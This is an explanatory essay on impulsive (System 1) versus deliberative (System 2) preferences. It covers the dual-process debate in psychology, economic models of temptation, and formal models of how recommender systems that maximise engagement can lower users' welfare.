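# System 1 and System 2 Preferences, and Which a Recommender Should Serve

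## What are System 1 and System 2 preferences, and how does a recommender meet them?

A System 1 preference is what a person goes for quickly, by habit or attraction. A System 2 preference is what the same person wants, or would want, after thinking it over. The labels come from psychology, where they name two kinds of thinking, and researchers have since applied them to preferences. Plainer names are *impulsive preference* and *deliberative preference*, though some authors write "reflective" instead of "deliberative". The difference matters for recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items people see on services such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Netflix, because they learn mostly from what people watch and click, and people often watch and click things they would not choose if they stopped to think.

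Suppose a viewer decides over lunch to watch a forty-minute documentary that evening. After dinner she opens a video app that has both the documentary and a stream of short clips, one of which is already playing. She watches it and keeps swiping to the next clip until bedtime an hour later, without ever opening the documentary. Her deliberative preference was for the documentary, but her impulsive preference was for each next clip. Her evening is hard to interpret partly because she never compared an hour of clips with the documentary and chose the clips.

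Either kind of preference can be for any type of content. At the end of a bad week, the same viewer might think it over and decide that she needs an hour of silly clips, in which case her impulse matches her considered preference. Someone else might put on documentaries out of pure habit.

### Where the labels come from

The psychologist Jonathan Evans, in *Dual Process Theories*, finds the idea in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and concludes that no recent author can claim to have originated it. Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace dual-process theories of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. Among the founding works they cite is a 1975 paper by Evans and his teacher Peter Wason on a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Psychologists working on attention, learning and social behaviour drew similar distinctions in their own terms, such as heuristic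 and analytic, associative and rule-based, or experiential and rational. In 2000 Keith Stanovich and Richard West gathered about a dozen of these pairs under the neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2".

In *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman brought the existing terms System 1 and System 2 to a general audience. He describes System 1 as mental activity that is quick and automatic, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, such as seeing at a glance that a face is angry. System 2 covers mental work that needs attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24.

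Kahneman's account of how the two systems interact connects them to preferences. System 1 keeps producing impressions, feelings and impulses, and most of the time System 2 adopts them with little or no change, which is usually fine. Sometimes System 2 overrules an impulse, so Kahneman puts it in charge of self-control. The viewer's evening fits this picture, since the urge to swipe comes by itself and stopping takes effort. Kahneman warns against taking the picture literally. He writes that a sentence with "System 2" as its subject is shorthand for a description and doesn't explain how the mind does the work. Some psychologists reject the division into two systems altogether.

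The two-system theory was awkward for economists, who commonly assume that consistent preferences guide people's choices. *The Battle Between Intuition and Deliberation*, a review of Kahneman's book in American Scientist, discusses this conflict and also complains that English already had perfectly good words for the two systems.

### Revealed, stated and deliberative preferences

A *revealed preference* is inferred from what a person does, while a *stated preference* is what the person reports when asked. Either kind can be impulsive or deliberative.

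If the viewer saved the documentary to her watchlist at lunch, she revealed a deliberative preference with an ordinary tap. Suppose that forty minutes into the clips, a box asks whether she wants more videos like this one. She taps "yes", perhaps because the clip is funny or perhaps to get rid of the box. That is a stated preference, but she has given it no more thought than her last swipe. If someone asks her the next morning how she would have liked to spend the evening, and she thinks about it for a minute, she may well say "with the documentary". Both answers are sincere, but only the second is deliberative because she thought about it before answering.

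Behaviour alone is even harder to interpret. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on another for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. He might enjoy videos of that kind and want more. The video might have caught his eye, though he has no preference between the two. It might have caught his eye even though he thinks it a waste of time and would rather have watched the one he skipped, or something else entirely. He might have hate-watched it, or he may not have watched it because his spouse was talking to him. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions alone. Someone who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed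 of having bought another pack.

### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms keep their algorithms mostly secret, but outsiders know something about how they work. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a general account from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found that recommenders on different platforms generally go through the same stages.

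The process starts with moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to rank lower later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On platforms where people follow accounts, such as Facebook, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. Netflix and other platforms without followed accounts usually select candidates with a smaller version of the main prediction model that needs less computation.

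Next, in the ranking stage, the system scores every candidate and sorts the list from highest to lowest. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, since the highest-scoring items may all be about the same news story. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalizes successive posts from the same author. The user sees the top of the final list.

The viewer's documentary could drop out at any of these stages, but the contest between it and the clips mostly takes place in the ranking. The formula that produces the scores is the *value model*. In most platform recommenders, Thorburn and colleagues write, it is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Engineers train machine-learning models on past engagement to make those predictions. Brown reproduces a simplified version of the formula:

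Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this item if it appears on her screen, and the other probabilities are defined the same way. Dwell time is how long she spends looking at the item. The terms with a minus sign estimate whether the item is of a kind the platform wants to demote, regardless of whether she would engage with it.

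The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, so this example uses minutes. The predictions below are hypothetical outputs of the platform's models for the viewer at nine in the evening. Only the weights come from the formula.

| Term | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: points | Documentary: prediction | Documentary: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
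| Comment | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.22** | | **1.88** |

The clip scores higher than the documentary, even after losing a full point as possible clickbait. The documentary's dwell time is small for a forty-minute film because it is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the 1 in 100 chance that she opens the film by the forty minutes she would spend on it if she did.

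The formula doesn't favour short videos as such. If the predicted chance that she opens the documentary rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, its score would rise to 3.48, well above the clip's. The prediction is low because on earlier evenings she, and people with similar histories, swiped past films like it. Tonight's hour of clips will go into the same record. Her decision at lunch affects the score only if she left a trace of it, such as the watchlist entry, and the engineers built their models to use that trace.

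The weights matter as much as the predictions, and people at the company are responsible for them. If they doubled the clickbait penalty, the clip's score would fall to 1.22 and it would lose. Thorburn and colleagues describe several ways of setting weights. YouTube emphasises watch time, while TikTok emphasises retention (whether users come back) and time in the app. Facebook personalises the weights to each user. Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to find the weights that most improve a single measure, such as retention. Weights also need adjusting when the interface changes. For example, if the "like" button gets bigger, people press it more and each press means less.

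"Optimising for engagement" fairly describes the main part of the formula but not all of it, and Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The other goals are not necessarily the user's, however. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) lists the usual targets as engagement, retention or revenue. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) also argue that most recommenders of any importance optimise for the short term, and so do less for users over a longer period than they could.

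### Why behaviour became the main input

Early recommenders typically worked from ratings. Users gave films or articles a score, and the software looked for others they might score highly. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes how recommenders came to rely on behaviour instead. Rating things takes time and effort, so ratings are always scarce, whereas ordinary use produces many clicks and viewing times, which are available immediately. Behaviour also suits A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of its product to two groups of users and compares what they do, including purchases and other actions that bring in money quickly.

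A stronger reason for using behavioural data was that the resulting recommendations often worked better. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite Xavier Amatriain, who judged from experience at Netflix and elsewhere that implicit signals were "almost always" superior to explicit ones. This matters, since a recommender full of films that people rated highly but never watched would not be very useful. But "worked better" here largely means that users responded more, which is itself behaviour, so such a test would miss any regret a viewer felt the next morning.

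In a 2014 keynote at the field's main conference, Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company's key measure, whether users were watching, could not distinguish someone who got value from the service from someone addicted to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen built on his example. They reasoned that when people say one thing and do another, they may not understand their own desires, in which case their behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on the past reinforce what they are trying to leave behind. The viewer may like the idea of documentaries more than she likes documentaries, or she may want to change what she watches. Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted platforms to keep using behavioural data but also to ask users, and to find out whether a recommender was feeding people's "better or lesser selves".

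Two years later, *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) introduced the terms System 1 and System 2 into the discussion. The paper is mostly a comic dialogue in which the executives of Gamaface, an imaginary technology company that guides the daily lives of three billion users, have to agree on how to measure what users really want. Randy, the libertarian, would keep measuring engagement and occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing right now. Harald, the user researcher, objects that people identify with their System 2, while System 1 usually determines what they do. He would have users look back over a timeline of their activities and rate how well each one matched their ideal self, and the company would then try to minimise regret. Nichola, the ethicist, distrusts regret because people tend to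 imagine that the alternative would have been better. She would draw instead on the wisdom of older people with similar tastes, or of psychologists and philosophers.

Randy's and Harald's measures could easily give opposite results for the viewer's evening. Halfway through the clips, she might tell Randy's pop-up that she is doing just what she wants. The next day, she might mark the whole hour as a waste on Harald's timeline. Lyngs and colleagues do not choose between the two measures, and they admit that there are few decisive arguments for any one measure. But they think some are clearly worse, including clicks and time spent. Their paper followed Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2018 that he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent", and that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions.

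The executives at Gamaface cannot settle which preferences a recommender should serve when a person's impulsive and deliberative ones conflict, or who has the right to decide. Harald suggests that the company help people reflect on what they want from life and then let them set their own nudges. Randy answers that most people are lazy, that sometimes they just want to indulge, and that nobody should make them feel bad about it.

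## Does psychology support the idea of two sets of preferences?

Randy and Harald disagree about what Gamaface should measure, but both assume that its users have two sets of preferences. Dual-process theory is the weaker claim that people reach judgements and decisions through two types of process, and psychologists still dispute even that.

Evans and Stanovich defend a fairly modest version. Type 1 processes, such as emotional reactions and well-practised skills, run automatically when triggered. They need little working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. Type 2 processes do need working memory. They let a person think through an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one, as the viewer does if she stops swiping and pictures herself tired at work tomorrow. The two types interact much as Kahneman's systems do. By 2013, both authors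 had stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2 because they suggest that each type comes from a single system in the brain, while Type 1 processes come from many.

That variety is one reason why having two types of process does not mean having two sets of preferences. A set of preferences ranks a person's options. The viewer's attraction to a funny clip, her habit of checking messages and her worry about missing news may have unrelated causes, and the theory does not require them to form one consistent ranking.

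Type 2 processing does not have its own ranking of preferences either. The viewer can use it to work out how much sleep she needs, to find better clips or to make excuses. On Wason's card puzzle, most people mistakenly turn over the cards that the rule mentions. Evans and Stanovich note that these people then defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

The theory comes closest to two sets of preferences in Stanovich's claim that the autonomous processes have "short-leashed goals", which they pursue unless overridden. Evans and Stanovich also cite a 2004 brain-imaging study in which Samuel McClure and colleagues linked choices of immediate money to the limbic system and choices of later money to frontal regions. Taken at face value, the study supports the idea that two processes are involved in choices between now and later, but it doesn't show that each process has settled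 preferences about other things, such as documentaries.

The theory also does not treat quick responses as errors. Evans and Stanovich say that how well these responses serve a person depends on the environment. They call an environment "benign" if it offers useful cues that people have had practice with. It is "hostile" if it lacks such cues, or if someone knows which cues trigger quick responses and arranges them for their own advantage, as in advertisements and supermarket layouts. A feed that ranks items by predicted clicks is plausibly another example, though they do not discuss one.

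### Do the features go together?

Lists of features that distinguish the two types usually have about a dozen entries. In these lists, Type 1 is fast, nonconscious, associative and prone to bias, while Type 2 is slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that these features do not reliably occur together. Someone typing a familiar password, for example, does it on purpose and can stop halfway, yet it takes almost no effort. In 2011 Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and that only two of these would occur if the features always went together.

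Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theorist who claims this, and they doubt that any theory in psychology could pass such a test. A theory of two types needs only one feature that always separates them. They choose autonomy as the defining feature of Type 1 and the use of working memory to think about imagined situations as that of Type 2. The other features on the list are correlates that appear under some conditions. For example, people can reason quickly and carelessly, so a fast answer does not prove that no reasoning took place.

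Some of the evidence for two systems comes from arguments whose conclusions are either believable or absurd. Participants heard that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and 71% accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although it doesn't follow. When an argument of the same form concluded that some millionaires are not rich, only 10% accepted it. Both belief and logic affect people's judgments, then, but a single process could weigh both. The better evidence comes from experiments in which people had to hurry or keep something else in memory. Logic then influenced their answers less and belief influenced them more, as one would expect if the logical answer depends on working memory and the believable one doesn't. If the task had simply become harder, people should have guessed more, and both influences should have weakened.

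Melnikoff and Bargh argued that psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into two types, because nobody has ever shown that four features (whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable) correlate, and there are good reasons to think they don't. Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, answered that this attacked an outdated theory, since one defining feature is enough to distinguish the types. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot yield a prediction. They also collected passages in which Pennycook and his co-authors still described Type 1 as fast and effortless and Type 2 as slow and demanding.

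The quotations are embarrassing, but the point about predictions is weaker. A process that needs working memory should do worse when memory is busy, and in the experiments it did. The defence therefore succeeds for a narrow theory about working memory, but not for the long list of features that most people have in mind when they talk about System 1 and System 2. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared the many rival labels, partly with a language model, and concluded that researchers mean much the same thing by them. Even if researchers agree on the description, the features in it may not always occur together.

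### Intuitions that are already right

Wim De Neys, who ran some of the memory experiments that Evans and Stanovich cite, now rejects the assumption that when two answers conflict, one of them can be reached only through deliberation. He calls this assumption "exclusivity" in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023).

His main evidence comes from experiments in which people answer the same question twice. The first time, they have to say whatever comes to mind, usually against a deadline or while memorising something. Then they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. Most people who finish with the right answer also gave it the first time. Some start with 10 cents and correct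 themselves, which is what the older theory predicts for everyone who ends up with 5.

Preventing deliberation also changes less than one might expect. De Neys cites a large study of standard reasoning problems in which time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. A meta-analysis of studies in which people chose whether to keep or share money found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised generous choices by 3.1% on average.

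Decisions about sharing are closer to preferences than puzzles are, since they have no correct answer. Researchers disagreed about which choice was the impulse. Some thought that people are selfish at first and need self-control to share, while others thought that people are generous at first and become selfish once they calculate. In the two-answer experiments, most people who chose selfishly after reflection had also chosen selfishly at first. If viewing is similar, many quick choices are the ones that people would make after thinking. But sharing experiments have no autoplay, and a single considered choice about money is weak evidence about the choice to watch a fortieth clip in one evening.

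De Neys also asks how people know when to start deliberating. The usual account, that System 2 detects a conflict between its own answer and System 1's, is circular because System 2 must already be working to have an answer. A low-effort check doesn't solve the problem. If it can produce the considered answer, deliberation is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with System 1's answer. Running both systems all the time would waste scarce attention and delay quick answers until the slow ones were ready. The theory describes the viewer as someone whose System 2 failed to step in, but it has no agreed account of what would have made System 2 do so.

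The idea of logical intuitions is controversial. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) concludes that Type 1 processing can pick up the logical structure of a problem. Two other papers from that year consider whether such intuitions involve any logic. One is *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, subtitled "All heuristics, no logic". The other, *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, compares logical intuitions with a simpler explanation, that people respond to surface matches, much as they pick the cards mentioned in the rule in Wason's selection task.

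Others go further than De Neys. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation at all, and would treat reasoning as a decision in which people weigh several cues. Sherman and Klein (2023) want researchers to test which features a process has instead of assigning it to a system in advance. That seems the safest advice for preferences too, because the viewer's swiping could be effortless without being unintended or hard to stop.

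### Economists' models of the same evening

Economists can describe the viewer's conflict without taking a side in this debate. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) sorts the main models into three groups: those in which a person's preferences change over time, those in which a person has two selves, and those in which some options tempt a single self.

*Present bias* belongs to the first group. In David Laibson's model from the 1990s, a person multiplies everything that lies in the future by some factor below 1, on top of any ordinary discount for delay. Suppose that more clips are worth 6 to the viewer while she watches and cost her 10 the next day in tiredness, and that future effects count half. At noon, both the clips and the tiredness are in the future:

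0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2

She plans to stop. In the evening the clips are in the present, so only the tiredness counts half:

6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1

She keeps watching. She is the same person she was earlier in the day, and the 6, the 10 and the one-half have not changed. Her plan reverses because the clips were in the future when she made it and are now in the present.

Such a reversal happens whenever the pleasure (here 6) is smaller than the full cost (10) but larger than the discounted cost (5). If she weighted the future by more than 0.6, she would stick to her plan. Ordinary impatience does not produce the reversal. If she were impatient in this way, she might halve the value of things for each step of delay, with one step from noon to evening and another from evening to the next day. The clips would then be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = +0.5 at noon and 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 in the evening, so she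 would plan to watch them and then do so.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished *naive* people, who do not foresee such reversals, from *sophisticated* people, who do. A naive viewer decides every day at noon that tonight will be different, while a sophisticated one might delete the app at lunch to prevent another reversal.

The model does not depend on how quickly the viewer decides, because in the evening she could do the second calculation carefully and still continue watching. The calculations also don't show whether her preference at noon or in the evening better reflects her interests.

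The second group divides the person into separate selves. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) described a far-sighted *planner* and a *doer* who cares only about the present. Like an employer with a short-sighted employee, the planner can change the doer's incentives or take options away. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) modeled a similar idea as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who each care only about the present. The long-run self can restrain the short-run self, but doing so lowers her own payoff. With the same numbers and no discount for the next day, continuing is worth 6 − 10 = −4 to the long-run self. If restraint lowers her payoff by 3, she stops. If she is worn out and restraint lowers it by 5, she does better by giving in. These selves are devices for calculation, and the models don't require them to exist in the brain. Kleinberg,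 Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) call theirs "system 1" and "system 2" in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, but say that they do not rely on the psychological connotations.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) kept one self and made temptation a property of the options, separate from their value. Their person has preferences about menus as well as about what is on them. If *u* is the value of an option and *v* its pull, a menu is worth

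(highest *u* + *v* on the menu) − (highest *v* on the menu)

and the person picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. Say the documentary has a value of 5 and no pull, while the clips have a value of 1 and a pull of 3. A menu with only the documentary is worth 5. Adding the clips changes nothing about her choice, since 5 + 0 still beats 1 + 3, but the menu is now worth 5 − 3 = 2. She watches the documentary and spends 3 on resisting the clips. If their pull rises to 6, she gives in, and the menu is worth 7 − 6 = 1.

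A platform's record that someone watched an hour of clips is compatible with all of these models, but the models imply different remedies. Hiding the clips from someone who would have resisted them anyway makes no difference if her only problem is present bias, but in the Gul and Pesendorfer and Fudenberg and Levine models, it spares her the effort of resisting.

### Four contrasts under one pair of labels

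People who speak of System 1 and System 2 preferences may mean any of four contrasts: automatic versus controlled choice, reward now versus later, merely desiring something versus also endorsing that desire, and what a person does versus what she says she wants. The viewer's evening is a natural example because it involves all four at once. She swipes automatically, for pleasure now, against her better judgement and contrary to what she would tell a friend she wants.

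The traits that distinguish System 1 from System 2 preferences don't have to occur together. Suppose a man decides in January to start each day with a language lesson instead of the news, and by June he opens the lesson while still half asleep. His habit is automatic, but in every other respect it looks like a System 2 preference. Or suppose a woman thinks it over and decides to watch a whole series on Thursday night, knowing she will be useless on Friday and judging that it's worth it. Her choice is deliberate and she stands by it, but it resembles a System 1 preference in that the pleasure comes first and the tiredness later.

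People can also have a preference that is deliberate, patient and openly stated but that they don't endorse. Someone with a grudge spends his evenings going through a rival's old posts to prepare an attack for next month. He plans carefully, gives up pleasure now for satisfaction later and tells his friends what he is doing, but he wishes he didn't want to do it. Philosophers call this kind of wish a second-order desire. Finally, what people say they want can differ from what they choose deliberately and endorse. A woman chooses gardening videos after some thought, because she wants to learn to prune and considers the time well spent. When asked in a survey what she would like to see more of, she answers "foreign news" because it sounds better.

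| Case | How it arises | When it pays off | Endorsed? | Do words match deeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning language lesson | **Automatically** | Later | Yes | Yes |
| Planned binge | Under control | **Now** | Yes | Yes |
| Grudge | Under control | Later | **No** | Yes |
| Gardening videos | Under control | Later | Yes | **No** |

Each case differs from the standard picture of a System 2 preference in only one column, so none of the four contrasts implies another. The cases show only that the contrasts can occur separately. They may still often occur together, but we would need evidence to know how often.

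What people order can conflict with what they watch, even when they never state a preference. *Recommendation and Temptation* reports that one of its three authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight. This doesn't show whether the order was a considered choice and the delay an impulse, since a person can order a film on a whim and put it off for good reasons.

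Asking the viewer the next morning has the same problem. By then she has had time to think, the clips are in the past, and she is talking instead of swiping. If she now prefers the documentary, any of those three changes could explain it.

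## What goes wrong when a platform treats engagement as preference?

A platform rarely asks a viewer anything the next morning, so it has to decide what to show her next from the record of what she did that evening. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a host at a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that one too, and goes home wishing he had eaten less. The host meant well and used the only evidence he had, and his reasoning would probably have worked if the bowl had held salad.

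In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that cares only about its user's welfare can still harm her, because it observes only how long she stays. They deliberately leave out advertising revenue, which people often suspect is why platforms waste their users' time. They point out that a browser plug-in written by an altruistic outsider to re-rank her feed would have the same problem, since it too would have only her activity to go by. They don't claim that real platforms are this benevolent, but if their argument is right, better motives alone would not fix the feed.

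### One item after another

In the model, the viewer goes through a stream of items one at a time. Four numbers describe her situation:

- *v* is what an item is worth to her on reflection, on average, while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is what she could get from doing something else in the time that one item takes, such as reading or sleeping.
- *q* is the *span* of the content, meaning the probability after each item that she still wants more.
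- *p* is its *moreishness*, the probability that an item draws her straight on to the next one.

If an item tempts a user to continue, she takes the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, she stops to think and leaves if she has had enough. Before she opens the app, she also weighs the whole visit, including the part she won't control, and stays away if she expects it to leave her worse off.

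Her session has two phases. In the first, she still wants to watch, so it makes no difference whether she continues on impulse or by judgement. After each item, she has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. She gains *v* from each item and gives up *W* to watch it, so the phase is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) to her.

In the second phase, she has had enough but may not be able to stop. She watches at least one unwanted item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). These items are worth nothing to her and each still costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives

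Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means what the visit is worth to her on reflection, compared with doing something else. If the first formula is negative, she doesn't visit, and both her utility and her session length are zero.

Suppose *W* = 1 and *v* = 2. The first four rows of the table describe feeds that differ only in moreishness. The last row describes a feed with no moreishness but a longer span.

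| Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that tried the first four feeds in order would see sessions grow from 5 items to 10 and take this as good news, while the value of a visit to the user fell from 5 to 0. If the platform then made the feed slightly more moreish, the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, as in the fourth row. This is because as long as she gains something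 from her visits, the platform can lengthen them by making the feed more moreish.

Sessions in the last two rows have the same average length, but one feed is worth 10 to her and the other nothing. The platform can't tell from average session length which feed it is running. Even the full distribution of session lengths may not help, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the result of the second formula. If items are worth 4 instead of 2, a feed with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 has a utility of 14, while one with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8 has a utility of 2. Both feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of six items. The platform needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether people keep coming back.

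Some critics of engagement make a broader claim. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), for example, asserts that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional System 1 responses, especially when people consume a lot of content, and that algorithms therefore learn reactive behaviour. This accurately describes the fourth feed, where the viewer didn't want half of what she watched, but not the fifth, where she wanted all ten items. The model doesn't show which feed is more common on real platforms.

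### Chips, salad and what lies between

A platform cannot set moreishness (*p*), span (*q*) or value (*v*) directly. It can select items by features it observes, such as topic, length or creator, and each selection comes with some combination of *p*, *q* and *v* that it does not observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach its *content manifold*. Whether longer sessions are good for users depends on the shape of this set.

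On a salad-like manifold, the items that keep people longer are also better, so a platform that pursues engagement serves its users well. On a manifold like the one in the first four rows of the table, pursuing engagement only makes the feed more moreish. Many real cases probably lie in between, because what grabs people is often also enjoyable on reflection. For example, a funnier clip is both better and harder to swipe away from.

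Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, with *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 as before. Without any moreishness, utility is 5 and sessions last 5 items. At *p* = 0.5, each item is worth 2.4, utility has risen to 6, and sessions are longer. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. At *p* = 0.8, sessions last 9 items and utility is 4.2. At about *p* = 0.9, sessions reach their maximum of between 13 and 14 items, and utility is zero. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement throughout and have no reason to stop at 0.5.

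The turning point is where the harm from extra items cancels the gain from better ones. The viewer wants five items on average, so raising *p* by 0.01 makes each of the five better by 0.008, a gain of 0.04. When the feed isn't moreish at all, the same step adds only about 0.01 unwanted items, and the harm from these is much less than the gain. At *p* = 0.5 it adds about 0.04, which cancels the gain. If α is the rate at which value rises with moreishness (0.8 here), some moreishness is good for the user only if α is greater than *W*(1 − *q*), which is 0.2 here. A viewer with a long span meets this condition more easily because she enjoys the improvement over more items.

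Engagement can also mislead when content is long and low in value, even if it isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, then it either has higher moreishness or combines a longer span with lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Someone who wants to fix a tap might need ten dull videos worth 1.3 each, for a utility of 10 × (1.3 − 1) = 3, or five good ones worth 2 each, for a utility of 5 × (2 − 1) = 5. The dull series keeps him twice as long, though he never watches anything on impulse. So a platform could not rely on viewing time even if all its users were perfectly deliberate. The number of views might be a better measure in such cases. On a poster about the model, the three researchers suggest that the calculus tutorial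 with the most views might be the best one.

They also show that a platform can safely maximise engagement if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For instance, if every item is worth 2 and *p* never exceeds 0.1, their bound implies that the user loses at most about 0.22 compared with the best available feed. But the platform can't see *p* or *v*, so it can't tell from session lengths whether it meets these conditions.

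### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

An app's design also affects moreishness. Autoplay raises *p* because the next item starts before the user can reconsider. It should have a large effect on content that already tempts people to continue and little effect on other content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using this difference to test how moreish content is. If a platform introduces autoplay and people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more educational science, the gossip is probably more moreish. The researchers acknowledge that the test depends on the designer being right about how autoplay works, which the data alone cannot establish.

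They treat a suggested break as an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, because a pause neither entertains the user nor satisfies her wish to watch. They also show that a feed mixed from several sources behaves like a feed with the weighted average of the sources' *p*, *q* and *v*, so the effect of breaks can be calculated. Suppose that one item in ten becomes a break that is worth nothing, takes as long as a clip, never tempts the user to keep watching and never leaves her feeling that she has had enough. On the moreish feed, with *p* = 0.8, the breaks raise her utility from 1 to about 1.9 and shorten her sessions from 9 items to about 8. On the feed that isn't moreish, with *p* = 0, they lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4.

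Many services show a menu instead of playing the next item automatically, as YouTube does with its suggested videos. Kleinberg and colleagues adapt the model to this case. Having to choose interrupts the user's momentum, but each thumbnail might attract her impulsively. If each option has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five options and 65% with ten. More options also improve the best one available to her when she does stop to think. On balance, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for her.

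Their counterexample shows that this is only a tendency. A user wants exactly one item and gives up an outside value of 1 for each item she watches. Every item is worth either 1.011 or 1.05, with equal probability, and has a 1% chance of attracting her impulsively. If the platform offers one option at a time, she always takes it. If it offers two, she is more likely to see a good one, but she also runs a greater risk of watching further items she doesn't want. An item worth 1.011 no longer justifies that risk, so when she stops to think and sees only such items, she leaves. The second option makes her better off but reduces how much she watches, so a platform that maximised engagement would remove it.

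### What the model takes for granted

The model contains an impulsive self and a deliberative self, and counts only what the deliberative self values. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this choice but don't argue that the deliberative self is the real one. Counting the impulsive self's pleasure could change the results. In the feed with *p* = 0.8, the viewer watches four items after she has had enough, which lowers the value of her visit by 4, to 1. If she got 0.75 of pleasure from each of those items, and that pleasure counted, they would lower the value by only 1, and the visit would be worth 4. If she got more than 1 from each, moreishness would benefit her. The mathematics doesn't determine whether such pleasure should count.

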